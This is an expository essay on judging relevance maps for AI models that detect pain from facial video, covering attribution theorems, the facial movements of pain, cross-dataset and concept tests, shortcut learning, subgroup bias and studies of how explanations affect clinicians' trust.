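A better formula can't solve some of these difficulties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Both properties are desirable, and integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both.

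Relevances can add up correctly and still mislead. Suppose a pain model looks only at the brow and gives a score of 0 when it is relaxed, 3 when it is moderately lowered and 2 when it is strongly lowered. For a face with a strongly lowered brow, completeness requires the brow's relevance to be 2 − 0 = 2, measured relative to a relaxed brow. Relaxing the brow slightly would raise the score, but a reader would naturally take the positive relevance to mean that it would lower the score. Every complete method has this problem, because completeness fixes the brow's relevance at 2 regardless of how the score changes near the actual face.

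The theorems show that such methods can fail for reasonably flexible kinds of model, including neural networks, but not that every map of every network is useless. They don't apply directly to the Chefer method, because its values neither add up to the score nor combine linearly. This isn't evidence that the method works, and only tests like SaCo can show how well it does on a particular model.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined exactly what they want to know, running the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method. For example, a hospital can test whether a pain model depends on the brow without using a relevance map. It can hide or edit the brow in several hundred clips, do the same with other regions of equal size, and compare the changes in the pain score. A map is more useful when nobody yet knows which region to test, and the same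 experiment can then check the regions the map highlights.

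## What attention to the mouth and eyes can and cannot tell

Gkikas and Tsiknakis noticed that attention tended toward the mouth and eyes, and each of the other five pain-video studies mentions at least one of these regions. Even if a map has passed tests like those above and the model did use these regions, whether it was responding to signs of pain depends on what faces do in pain and what else moves the mouth or eyelids.

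### The movements that recur

Psychologists who code faces in pain keep finding the same few movements: narrowed eyes, furrowed brows, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, an open mouth, and closed eyes. The systematic review *Facial muscle movements encoding pain* (Kunz, Meixner and Lautenbacher, 2018) found that narrowed eyes (AU6 or AU7) were the most frequent. People rarely make all five at once.

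Kunz and Lautenbacher (2014), in *The faces of pain*, asked whether combinations of facial movements differ at random from person to person. They applied painful heat to two groups of healthy volunteers, 128 and 112 people, and used cluster analysis to look for movements that occurred together. They found four patterns, and a fifth group of volunteers whose faces did not respond. Nearly two thirds of the volunteers kept to one pattern across different social situations.

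Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues (2021), in *Faces of clinical pain*, repeated the analysis with 126 of the shoulder patients behind the UNBC-McMaster archive. They used recordings in which a physiotherapist moved the painful arm, and coded all 44 action units instead of the 11 coded originally.

| Pattern | Shoulder patients | Volunteers with heat pain |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed eyes alone | about 40% | not found |
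| Narrowed eyes, open mouth | about 20% | 20–29% |
| Narrowed eyes, wrinkled nose | about 20% | 37–53%, with furrowed brows |
| Narrowed eyes, furrowed brows | about 10%, with closed eyes | 13–21% |
| Raised eyebrows | not found | found, share not stated |
| No visible response | about 10% | 15–23% |

Raised eyebrows may be a reaction to the experimental method more than to pain. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the sudden heat surprised the volunteers, and *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* drops this pattern as too unstable to use.

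When the patients repeated the arm movements, 39 percent changed group, so the patterns aren't fixed types of people. Age, sex, medication and reported pain level did not predict a patient's group. The analysis rescaled each person's facial movements to remove differences in expressiveness, so a pattern may be clear in the statistics but barely visible on video.

A model that had learned all this would produce maps that vary between patients. For a patient who only narrows the eyes, for example, the mouth should add little to the pain score.

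### Better evidence for the eyes than for the mouth

Narrowed eyes occur in every pattern found in the patients. In the first round of arm movements, Kunz and colleagues counted about 121 instances per 100 movements. The rate exceeds 100 because some patients narrowed their eyes more than once during a movement. An open mouth came next, at 56, followed by a wrinkled nose at 40, closed eyes at 34 and furrowed brows at 33.

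The open mouth was the second most common movement, but the PSPI has no term for it. The closest movement the PSPI includes is a raised upper lip. If a model trained on PSPI labels relies on the mouth, it may have learned to detect the raised lip, or that mouths tend to open when the movements in the formula occur. On BioVid, an open mouth can help a model directly. The relevance map is probably too coarse to separate the upper lip from the gap below it.

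Mouth movement also varies with the kind of pain. *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)* found that people parted their lips more often when an instrument pressed on them than when a laser heated their skin. The same study found lowered brows and tightened lids far more often in posed pain faces than in spontaneous ones. A model trained partly on posed photographs might therefore produce maps that match the textbook face of pain more closely than most patients' faces do.

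*Decoding pain through facial expressions* reports that in people with migraine, the eyelids tightened more and the mouth stretched less in the stronger pain condition than in the painless one. A model could correctly use the mouth in these patients by treating a stretched mouth as evidence against pain.

Some evidence suggests that the regions also carry different information. *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia* links narrowed eyes to the sensory side of pain, roughly how strong it is, and the brows and nose to the affective side, how unpleasant it is. If that is right, a model that relies on the eyes alone could track the strength of pain fairly well but miss much of the distress.

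### Other reasons for the same movements

Narrowed eyes are the best-supported sign of pain, but they also occur in anger, happiness and disgust. Kunz and colleagues therefore suggest looking for narrowed eyes first and then for one of the other movements. If narrowed eyes are the only sign, they still consider pain a good hypothesis but would want more information. This advice is sensible, but the largest group of their own patients falls into that uncertain category.

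*Faces of Pain in Dementia* illustrates how little one facial movement can reveal about the severity of pain. Carers used a pain assessment tool that detects action units, and their records included 1,712 episodes of high pain and 20,482 of low pain. The tool detected raised cheeks in 39.7 percent of the high-pain episodes and 24.3 percent of the low-pain ones. Because low pain was so much more common, only about 12 percent of the episodes with raised cheeks were high-pain episodes, compared with 8 percent of all episodes.

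Smiles are harder still to interpret. They occurred about 10 times per 100 arm movements in the shoulder patients' first round. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* argues that the smile muscle often accompanies pain but probably marks a different process, and that automated systems don't seem to have made this distinction. A model that uses the corners of the mouth might have learned how people cope with pain in front of a stranger, and it could still predict the label quite well.

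### Faces that show nothing

Twenty of BioVid's 87 volunteers, or 23 percent, had no visible reaction to the heat. Such people are not necessarily in less pain. In the study of shoulder patients, the dozen or so who showed no reaction rated their pain about the same as the others did, although a real difference could go undetected in a group that small.

Human observers do poorly with these recordings too. In *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* (Othman, Werner and colleagues, 2021), two people watched clips of volunteers who received heat or electrical stimulation at three strengths, or none. The observers told the seven conditions apart better than chance, but only about one percentage point better than a simple baseline program. Two of the study's other models did six or seven points better than the observers. Their training data included extra copies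 of clips that a classifier had already recognised with some confidence, on the assumption that these clips showed a visible reaction. This improved results on all clips, including those with little or no visible reaction.

A relevance map can't highlight a movement that didn't happen. If a patient in severe pain lies still and the model classifies the video as "no pain", a faithful map for that classification may highlight the relaxed eyes. That location would make anatomical sense even though the classification was wrong.

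### The case for taking reassurance

A map that highlights the mouth and eyes still gives some information about the model. A model trained on uncropped video might rely on the physiotherapist's hands, the bedding or a cable. If the map is faithful, highlighting on the face rules out a model that looks only at those. The map can also be evidence against some cues within the face. For example, a model that depended on the pulse would probably use the skin of the forehead and cheeks as well. The match with anatomy is some evidence in itself, because narrowed eyes are the movement most reliably linked to pain in the research.

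*eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) describes a mobile app that classifies newborns' faces as in pain or not. Its developers found that the most important areas were the nasolabial groove (the fold between nose and mouth), the open mouth and the protruding tongue, and deemed these clinically relevant. The survey also presents their agreement with clinical expectation as a good thing. These areas are much more specific than "the mouth", which makes the match more impressive. But the map marks only pixels, and the description of the mouth as "open" came from a person looking at the photograph underneath.

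The cues that a relevance map can rule out also depend on what the developers left in the images. In *Automated facial recognition system using deep learning for pain assessment in adults*, Sabater-Gárriz, Gaya-Morey and colleagues (2024) cropped each image to the face and painted everything behind the person white, so no map was needed to show that the models ignored the background.

### Where, but not what

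A relevance map doesn't show what the model detected in a patch. Talking, yawning, smiling and grimacing all change the same patches around the mouth. A map of one frame also can't distinguish a blink from eyes shut in pain, because Kunz and colleagues count eye closure as a sign of pain only when it lasts more than half a second.

Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, trained twelve networks to recognise anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They made maps with LIME, which estimates how much each region of an image matters by hiding different combinations of regions. They then warped the maps onto a standard face and averaged them. The mouth was important for every emotion, and the eyes for fear and surprise. A model that attends to the mouth and eyes could therefore have been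 trained to recognise almost any expression.

Two of the networks, VGG16 and VGG19, had much the same map for all six emotions, yet they classified at least 80 percent of the test images correctly. The location of the relevance therefore mostly did not show how they told a happy face from an angry one.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues also compared the maps with the areas where each emotion's action units should appear. The average overlap was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.18 for fear to 0.42 for disgust. LIME divided each image into only about 30 regions, so the overlap could hardly have been perfect. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a model bad just because its map misses the expected muscles.

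A model may also use the mouth and eyes because they help it recognise people. In the work of Gkikas and colleagues, the maps already highlighted the mouth when the model had been trained only on face recognition. Gaya-Morey and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a network trained to recognise people developed units that responded to particular expressions, although not in a reliably human-like way. The features for recognising people and for reading expressions may therefore be hard to separate even inside the network, let alone on a map.

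The clearest case in pain research comes from adults with cerebral palsy, which can affect control of the facial muscles. Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues trained ten networks on 2,583 images of 285 people from three pain datasets, then tested them on 109 images of adults with the condition. For the two best networks, the important regions were largely the same in both groups. But the best accuracy on the adults with cerebral palsy was only 62.67 percent, compared with at most about 70 percent on people from the original datasets who were left out of training. Four other networks labelled most images as pain, correctly classifying at least 80 percent of the pain images but no more than 20 percent of the painless ones.

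Sabater-Gárriz and colleagues suggest that the matching regions point to a similar expression of pain in the two groups. They also warn that some people with cerebral palsy may smile or laugh when in pain, and they suspect that open mouths and exposed teeth caused the false alarms. A reaction to open mouths would explain the maps just as well as a similar expression of pain, because a network that reacts to any open mouth will give the mouth high relevance in both groups, whatever the reason it is open.

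### How far a map should change an opinion

A short calculation can show how strongly attention to the mouth and eyes suggests that a model relies on signs of pain (a sound model) rather than on other cues that correlate with the pain labels (a shortcut model). The figures are illustrative, because nobody has counted how often each kind of model produces relevance maps that highlight these areas.

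Suppose that 100 sound models and 100 shortcut models are all trained on cropped faces, and that the maps of 90 sound models and 80 shortcut models highlight the mouth and eyes. The shortcut models focus there because they rely on things like talking or blinking. Of these 170 models, 90 are sound, so seeing such a map raises the chance that a model is sound from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

Suppose 80 of the sound models and only 20 of the shortcut models pass a different test. Of the 100 models that pass, 80 are sound, so a pass raises the chance that a model is sound from 50 to 80 percent.

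| What the developer observes | Share of sound models | Share of shortcut models | Chance that the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on mouth and eyes, cropped video | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Focus elsewhere, cropped video | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Focus on mouth and eyes, uncropped video with many background cues | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A pass on the other test | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The second row shows that an unexpected map can be more informative than an expected one, since it changes the estimate by 17 points, compared with 3 for the expected map. An expected map is most reassuring in the third row, where many shortcuts lie outside the face and the map rules them out.

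A reader who thinks few shortcut models focus on the mouth and eyes can assume a lower share, but it would have to be about 22 percent or less for the map to be as informative as the other test. That seems optimistic for video cropped to the face, because people use their mouths and eyes for much besides expressing pain.

Making more maps of the same kind does little to show whether a model relies on a shortcut. Maps from a hundred clips show more precisely which parts of the face the model gives relevance to, but if a shortcut model would favor the same parts, it would do so in most of those clips too.

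The location of relevance is more useful when two explanations predict different places. To test this, a developer could have coders sort some clips by Kunz and Lautenbacher's patterns and then compare the maps. If the model responds to each person's expression, relevance should shift toward the nose in people who wrinkle it and toward the mouth in people who open it. If relevance stays in the same place for everyone, the model may use that region in any face. A shift wouldn't prove that the model recognises pain, since it could respond to disgust in the same way, but fewer models that rely on shortcuts would produce one.

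### Comparing maps with where people look

Another approach is to compare the regions a relevance map highlights with those that human observers use. *Understanding disagreement between humans and machines in XAI* (Pirie, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares maps from explanation methods with human assessments for pain in newborns. It scores the methods on faithfulness, agreement and robustness, which is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. A related doctoral paper by Pirie, *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, states that the methods were Grad-CAM and integrated gradients and that the human assessments were heat maps of attention.

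Both people and models focused on the nose, mouth and eyes. Developers would hope for this result, but it has the limits described above, because an observer and a model can focus on the same mouth and respond to different features of it.

Pirie and colleagues found region-based relevance maps more stable and more intuitive than pixel-based ones. If one map peaks at the left corner of the mouth and another at the lower lip, they disagree pixel by pixel, but both count as "mouth" when relevance is summed by region. Some of the extra agreement must therefore come from the coarser units, and summing may hide the difference between a smile and an open mouth.

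Agreement was higher for images of pain than for images without it, which Pirie and colleagues attribute to clearer visual cues. Published examples of obvious pain will therefore tend to overstate how human-like a model is on calm faces, where false alarms occur.

More faithful explanations could agree less with one another at the level of pixels, while more robust ones tended to agree more. Anyone choosing a map therefore can't safely rely on agreement between methods in place of a faithfulness test. Pirie describes an earlier study in which machine-learning practitioners struggled to resolve conflicts between explanation methods and often chose by personal preference, such as picking the newest method or the one they liked best.

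## Testing whether the model learned pain or a habit of the dataset

A cross-dataset test runs a model on recordings from a dataset it was not trained on. The model should still work there if it learned how people show pain, but do worse if it learned how one group of volunteers behaved or how one camera recorded them. In 2022, Prajod and colleagues combined such a test with relevance maps, then checked whether the maps had led them to the right conclusion.

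### Two models that swap datasets

Prajod and colleagues trained two convolutional networks of the same design, one on UNBC-McMaster and one on BioVid. Both started from the same network, already trained to recognise emotions in photographs. From BioVid they used only the clips without pain and those at the highest heat, and took the frame at four seconds, when facial activity tends to peak. They left out the 20 volunteers who showed no visible reaction. The test images came from four people in UNBC-McMaster and 15 in BioVid, none of whom appeared in the training data.

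| Trained on | Tested on | No-pain images classified correctly | Pain images classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | UNBC-McMaster | 71% | 88% | 83% |
| UNBC-McMaster | BioVid | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| BioVid | BioVid | 87% | 54% | 70% |
| BioVid | UNBC-McMaster | 80% | 61% | 67% |

The UNBC model still found nearly all the pain images in BioVid, but it also classified 72 percent of the painless ones as pain. The BioVid model did about equally well on both datasets, although it missed nearly half the pain images in BioVid.

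Accuracy alone is a poor guide here because it depends on the share of test images that show pain. Judging from the figures, that share was about 70 percent in the UNBC test set, so labeling every image "pain" would have been more accurate than the BioVid model, which scored 67 percent. Averaging the accuracies for the two classes avoids this problem. On that measure, the UNBC model fell from 80 to 59 percent, and the BioVid model stayed at about 70.

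Swapping datasets changes the labels as well as the people, since one dataset's labels are based on facial movement and the other's on temperature. Some of the UNBC model's drop in performance could come from the change in labels. But *ReMiX-MAE* (2026) describes models trained on video of patients and tested on UNBC-McMaster, with patients' own pain ratings as the labels in both datasets and the same cut-offs between pain levels. All the methods still did worse on UNBC-McMaster.

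Success on a very similar dataset is weaker evidence that a model learned pain. Prajod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models transferred well between BioVid and the X-ITE dataset. Both datasets used heat on healthy volunteers, so the models could have relied on a habit common to people in heat experiments and still transferred well.

### From subtracted maps to a hypothesis

To find how the two models differed, Prajod and colleagues made an LRP map from each model for the same image and subtracted one map from the other. Suppose the UNBC model gives the eyes a relevance of 0.6 and the mouth 0.2, while the BioVid model gives them 0.3 and 0.5. Both maps highlight the eyes and mouth, but subtracting them shows that the UNBC model gives the eyes 0.3 more relevance and the BioVid model gives the mouth 0.3 more.

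Visual inspection of the subtracted maps showed that the UNBC model relied more on the eyes, especially closed ones, while the BioVid model relied more on the mouth, especially when the teeth were visible.

Closed eyes and an open mouth are both on the psychologists' list of pain movements, so either model would have passed a check limited to whether it used the mouth and eyes. A reader who saw only one model's maps would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

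Subtracting one map from another requires both to be on the same scale. Prajod and colleagues chose a form of LRP in which a map's values add up to the model's pain score, so a higher score gives a map with a larger total. If one model scores an image 4 and the other scores it 2, and relevance is spread across both maps in the same proportions, the first model will seem to use every region more. Dividing each map by its total would remove this effect. Anyone repeating the comparison with the Chefer method would also need this step, because that method's values don't add up to the score.

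### Looking for the concept inside the network

The maps highlighted the eyes, which the researchers interpreted as the model responding to closed eyes. They checked this interpretation with a concept test, which measures how clearly a network's internal features represent something a person can name.

Two of the researchers labelled every test image according to whether both eyes were closed, and a third person settled disagreements. They then ran the images through each pain model and recorded the output of its last pooling layer, a late stage of the network. They trained a simple linear classifier to recognise closed eyes from that output alone. If the classifier does better with one model's output than with another's, the first model probably represents closed eyes more clearly. They did the same for visible teeth.

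| Concept | F1 with the UNBC model's features | F1 with the BioVid model's features |
|---|---|---|
| Closed eyes | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Visible teeth | 73.5% | 82.5% |

Both differences go in the direction the maps suggested, but the one for closed eyes is only about three points. Prajod and colleagues report very small p-values from 500 repetitions, but these reused the same images in different splits. They therefore show that the gap is stable for those images, not that it would appear with other people. Training the two pain models four more times gives better evidence, since the models again differed significantly on both concepts.

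About 90 percent of the images with visible teeth came from BioVid, so a linear classifier could have scored better at detecting teeth by recognising BioVid's camera or lighting. Repeating the test within BioVid alone would rule this out. The researchers also tested their hypotheses on the same images they had used to form them, so a test on images of new people would be fairer.

Concept tests also have a more basic limit: they can show that a network contains information, but not that it uses it. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. The UNBC model could represent closed eyes clearly without relying on them much. Testing this would require opening or closing the eyes in an image and seeing whether the pain score changes.

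### How much closed eyes can explain

While labelling the images, Prajod and colleagues noticed closed eyes in about 20 percent of BioVid's no-pain test images. They suggest this could explain the UNBC model's false alarms, and it is probably part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason.

Of every 100 no-pain images, the model classified 72 as pain, but only about 20 of the 100 showed both eyes closed. Even if the model got all 20 of those wrong, it also got 52 of the other 80 wrong. That is an error rate of 65 percent, compared with 29 percent for no-pain images from the model's own dataset. Half-closed eyes might explain some of these other errors, but nobody has tested this.

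Closed eyes are also not clearly a shortcut, because they can be a real sign of pain. Dai, Broekens and Truong (2019) report in *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics* that the UNBC patients watched the camera and closed their eyes only to blink or when in pain. Many of the 20 BioVid volunteers they examined kept their eyes closed for most of the experiment, and some for all of it, so closed eyes were nearly meaningless as a sign of pain in that group.

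The PSPI formula adds to the problem, because a resting person with closed eyes scores 1. A model that called such a person "in pain" could match its training label and still be wrong about the pain. Prajod and colleagues point out that the formula also ignores an open mouth, so a UNBC-McMaster image that shows one may be labelled as no pain. A model trained on that dataset would then be less likely to learn to use visible teeth as a sign of pain.

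### High accuracy without recognising pain

Three years earlier, Dai and colleagues were building a pain detector for a physiotherapy robot. Their first system used the program OpenFace to measure action units, then classified them as pain or no pain. It reached 85 percent accuracy on UNBC-McMaster, but with a live camera it classified every facial movement as pain. The no-pain images in its training data were mostly still faces, so it could reach that accuracy by separating movement from stillness.

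They then added photographs of people showing emotions as examples of "no pain" and trained a convolutional network directly on the images. The network reached about 97 percent accuracy with one collection of photographs, and with another, about 99 percent of its pain predictions were correct. In a live test, it classified every posed expression, including posed pain, as "no pain" with a confidence of 0.9.

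All the pain images showed the same 25 people, so the network might have learned to recognise them. To check, Dai and colleagues added 3,000 calm images from the same archive. The network distinguished these from the pain images, so it had learned more than who the people were. It still did not classify posed pain as pain, and Dai and colleagues concluded that it had learned what pain looks like on those 25 faces.

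This is plausible, but it isn't the only possible explanation, though they say it is. The live tests were informal pilots with a different camera, and posed pain can differ from real pain. A relevance map might not have revealed the failure, because those 25 people also express pain with their mouths and eyes.

### Happy faces classified as pain

A model that can tell pain from calm faces may still confuse pain with other expressions. In *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019) trained a face-recognition network to distinguish pain, happiness and disgust in BioVid recordings. In its best test run, the network reached 67 percent accuracy and classified 28 percent of the happy images as pain.

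Weitz and colleagues examined LRP maps that highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth for both pain and happiness. They suggest that this overlap may help explain the low accuracy. That is possible, but the maps can't establish it. Weitz and colleagues also conclude that highlighted pixels alone don't show people a clear difference between the classes.

They also made LIME maps, some of which marked areas outside the face. In one UNBC image, a patch of hair was marked as evidence for pain. A developer can test such a result, for example by replacing the hair and checking whether the classification changes.

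### Measuring relevance inside action-unit regions

If a network is trained to detect one facial movement, the area where relevance should fall can be defined more precisely than "mouth and eyes". Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, trained a network to detect eight action units linked to pain. They drew a box around the region where each should appear and calculated the share of a map's positive relevance that fell inside it.

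The share was rarely much above one half, and for brow lowering (AU4) it was 0.50, even though the network outperformed OpenFace on every action unit the two had in common. Some maps highlighted the white background. Rieger and colleagues concluded that the network's decisions were not reasonable given what experts know about faces.

That conclusion seems too strong for the average case, because the test doesn't compare the share of relevance inside the box with the size of the box. If the box covers 10 percent of the image, a share of 0.50 means the relevance inside it is five times as concentrated as it would be if spread evenly. The maps that highlighted a blank background are more worrying.

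Their figures also show that relevance in the right location doesn't guarantee good detection. When they applied the network to UNBC-McMaster, 69 percent of the relevance for nose wrinkling (AU9) fell inside the box in images where the network detected the movement correctly, but its F1 score for that movement was only 0.09. For parted lips (AU25) in the main evaluation dataset, the share was 47 percent and the F1 score was 0.83.

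### Using the PSPI formula as a known answer

Researchers usually can't say which evidence a model should use, but with PSPI they can, because the label is a fixed combination of six action units. Huynh and colleagues used this definition in 2026 to test whether a model's explanation of a pain prediction included the right movements.

Their network turns a face into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each action unit, and predicts pain only from that list. Setting a number to zero removes that unit from the evidence. During training, they penalised the network if removing one of the six units in the PSPI pain formula failed to lower the pain score, or if removing any other unit changed it. They then tested the network on people who were not in the training data and measured how much the units it relied on overlapped with those in the formula.

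| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the six PSPI units | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| PSPI units whose removal moved the score the right way | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Other units whose removal left the score nearly unchanged | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| AUC for detecting pain | 0.83 | 0.79 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a random pain image a higher score than a random no-pain image. The penalty made the explanations much more faithful to the formula but made detection slightly worse.

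The 0.08 is striking because the labels came from exactly these six movements. A model could predict the labels fairly well while hardly depending on the numbers meant to represent those movements. The model may have relied on other movements that tend to occur with these six. The numbers may also have tracked the six movements poorly. Huynh and colleagues give this as the reason agreement stopped at 0.57.

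The paper states that its score measures faithfulness to a structure the researchers supplied, not whether the network discovered it. In a related experiment on emotions, a network trained with a scrambled list of which movements belong to which emotion had an agreement of 0.71 with the scrambled list and 0.44 with the original. High agreement therefore shows that the training worked, whether or not the list was right. The experiments changed the network's internal list of numbers, not the image, so they don't test relevance maps directly.

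Even perfect agreement with PSPI would not show that a model recognises felt pain. PSPI misses pain that doesn't show on the face, and it can rise and fall while the pain stays constant. Othman and colleagues point out that it also counts many expressions of happiness or disgust as painful. A broad smile that raises the cheeks to level C (3 points) has a PSPI of 3, which Dai and colleagues used as their threshold for pain. A model could reproduce this score by correctly detecting the raised cheeks and still mistake the smile for pain. A model that correctly used an open mouth as a sign of pain would agree less with PSPI, which doesn't count mouth opening.

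### What could 66 percent accuracy on mild heat rest on?

Gkikas and Tsiknakis reported 65.95 percent accuracy in separating clips without pain from clips with mild heat. Yet *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) leaves out BioVid's lower heat levels because earlier work found minimal facial activity at those levels. Prajod and colleagues left them out for much the same reason.

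Random guessing on 3,480 clips would almost never give a result so far above 50 percent. Recognising the volunteers wouldn't help the model, because each contributed 20 clips to each class. Either the model used something else or the way the researchers selected the result raised the figure, but no published test shows which. The table lists some possible explanations, each with an experiment that could distinguish it from the others.

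| Candidate | How it could raise accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slight facial movement | People react too weakly for an observer to notice | Have coders mark every movement, then measure accuracy on clips with none |
| Head motion | People turn or pull back from the heat | Measure accuracy on pairs of clips with matching head motion |
| Skin colour | The heat changes the pulse | Remove colour changes at the speed of a pulse and test again |
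| Recording conditions | The two kinds of clip differ in light, background or timing | Hide the face completely and retrain |
| Choice of training stage | The researchers keep the version that does best on the test person | Shuffle the labels within each person and repeat the whole procedure |

Slight facial movement is the most welcome explanation, but there is little evidence for it. Dai and colleagues tested their best action-unit model on 20 BioVid volunteers and counted a clip as pain if at least one frame looked painful. The model flagged 41.5 percent of the clips without pain, 41.25 percent of those with the mildest heat and 56.75 percent of those with the highest. However, it had learned from strong expressions of shoulder pain, so a model trained on BioVid might detect movements that this one missed. Another test is to run Gkikas and Tsiknakis's model on the 20 volunteers who never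 reacted visibly. If it does as well on them as on everyone else, it probably isn't relying on expression.

Head motion could still show after the face is aligned, as blur or as a change in which side of the face is visible. Head motion would be a legitimate sign of pain, but a map that highlighted the jaw because of it would mislead a reader who took the highlighting as evidence of a facial expression.

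A pain model could detect the pulse from changes in skin colour, as RhythmFormer and the software described in *Depression Recognition using Remote Photoplethysmography from Facial Videos* (2022) do. Gkikas and Tsiknakis's experiments with fewer frames don't rule this out. Their model's accuracy on mild heat was still 65.40 percent with 35 frames per clip, but this frame count is about six frames per second, enough to follow a normal pulse. They also distorted the training images at random, which probably made small colour changes harder to learn.

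The random order of the heat levels protects against a gradual change in the room's lighting, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the no-pain clips match the others in everything but pain. If a model can tell the two kinds of clip apart with the face hidden, it is using cues from the recording or from body movements.

The last candidate is that the version of the model was chosen by its score on the test clips, which could raise the reported accuracy whatever the videos show. The paper lists 200 rounds of training and doesn't describe a separate group of people for deciding which version to keep. Each test person had only 40 clips in this task. Someone who guessed all 40 at random, repeated this 20 times and kept the best attempt would score about 65 percent on average. The gain would be smaller for a real network because its successive versions resemble each other, and nothing in the paper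 shows that Gkikas and Tsiknakis chose their results this way. With shuffled labels, a sound procedure should score close to 50 percent.

Several of these causes could be at work together, and a relevance map can help decide which to test first. Relevance spread over the forehead and cheeks would suggest starting with the pulse, and relevance along the edge of the face would suggest starting with head motion.

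### The order in which to run the tests

The developer should first test the model on another dataset, because this needs no new labels and can reveal a serious failure within a day. The dataset should differ from the training data in the people, the cause of the pain and the recording setup. The developer should report results separately for pain and no pain, since the UNBC model's overall accuracy did not show that nearly all its new errors were false alarms.

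The next step is a concept test, and the false alarms can help researchers choose the concepts. If the relevance maps for the false alarms highlight the eyes, they can label a few hundred images for closed eyes, half-closed eyes and blinks, and test each concept separately. For a vision transformer, the natural features to use are the class token's values after the last layer.

Edited faces can then show whether the model uses the concept. For *Pain in 3D*, Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025) created 2,500 artificial people, each with a neutral face and several pain expressions. Their software sets each of the six PSPI movements separately, so a developer could close a person's eyes, leave the rest of the face relaxed and record the change in the pain score. Under the PSPI formula, the score should rise by 1 point out of 16. If the model gives a high score instead, it relies too heavily on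 closed eyes. Testing the hypothesis about teeth would require edits beyond those six movements.

Artificial faces may also contain flaws that affect a model in ways real faces don't. There is some evidence that these faces are realistic enough to be useful. When Lin and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer on them before training it on UNBC-McMaster, the correlation between its estimates and the real PSPI scores rose from 0.28 to 0.44. A developer should still repeat the most important edits on photographs of real people.

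Subgroup comparisons come last because the earlier tests suggest which groups to compare. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing pain model on artificial faces of different ages, genders and ethnicities. The model's AUC was 0.729 for young adults and 0.663 for older adults, and 0.749 for women and 0.670 for men. An earlier evaluation on real people had found nearly equal results for men and women.

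Average precision was slightly higher for the older faces (0.718 against 0.713), but it depends on how common pain is in the test set. Pain made up 55 percent of the older set and 47 percent of the younger one, so AUC gives the fairer comparison. Some of the gap may also come from how the image generator draws pain on older faces.

Automatic coding can introduce its own bias. Taati and colleagues used a commercial program to measure action units, and it failed to detect a face in 29.9 percent of the pain images of Black people, compared with 3.6 percent for White people. A developer who used such a program to select test images would lose many of the images that most needed checking.

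Groups can also be defined by behaviour. For a model trained on UNBC-McMaster, an important group would be people who rest with their eyes closed, as many patients in hospital beds do.

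## What relevance maps do to clinicians' judgement, and what else can be shown

A developer could run all of these tests and still not know whether nurses should see the map, because that depends on what nurses do with it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for reporting on explanations in medical AI, holds that only studies in which medical professionals evaluate the explanations can show that the explanations are useful. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of this kind for pain video, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of X-rays and other scans.

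### Trust and warranted trust

A relevance map can make clinicians trust a model more without giving them better reasons to trust it. The map helps if it leads them to accept more of the model's correct outputs and fewer of its wrong ones.

A map can raise a nurse's overall accuracy just by making the nurse accept more of the model's outputs, right or wrong. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 clips, and a nurse accepts 80 percent of its correct outputs and 50 percent of its wrong ones. The nurse accepts 56 correct outputs and rejects 15 wrong ones, and so is right on 71 clips. If a map raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the nurse is right on 63 + 12 = 75 clips, but catches 12 of the model's 30 errors instead of 15. On a ward where the same model is right on only 40 of 100 clips, the map would lower the number of clips the nurse gets right from 62 to 60.

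*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that compared AI advice with and without written explanations. The explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

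### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative trial with clinicians. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

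| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0 percent. The biased model lowered accuracy by about eleven percentage points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

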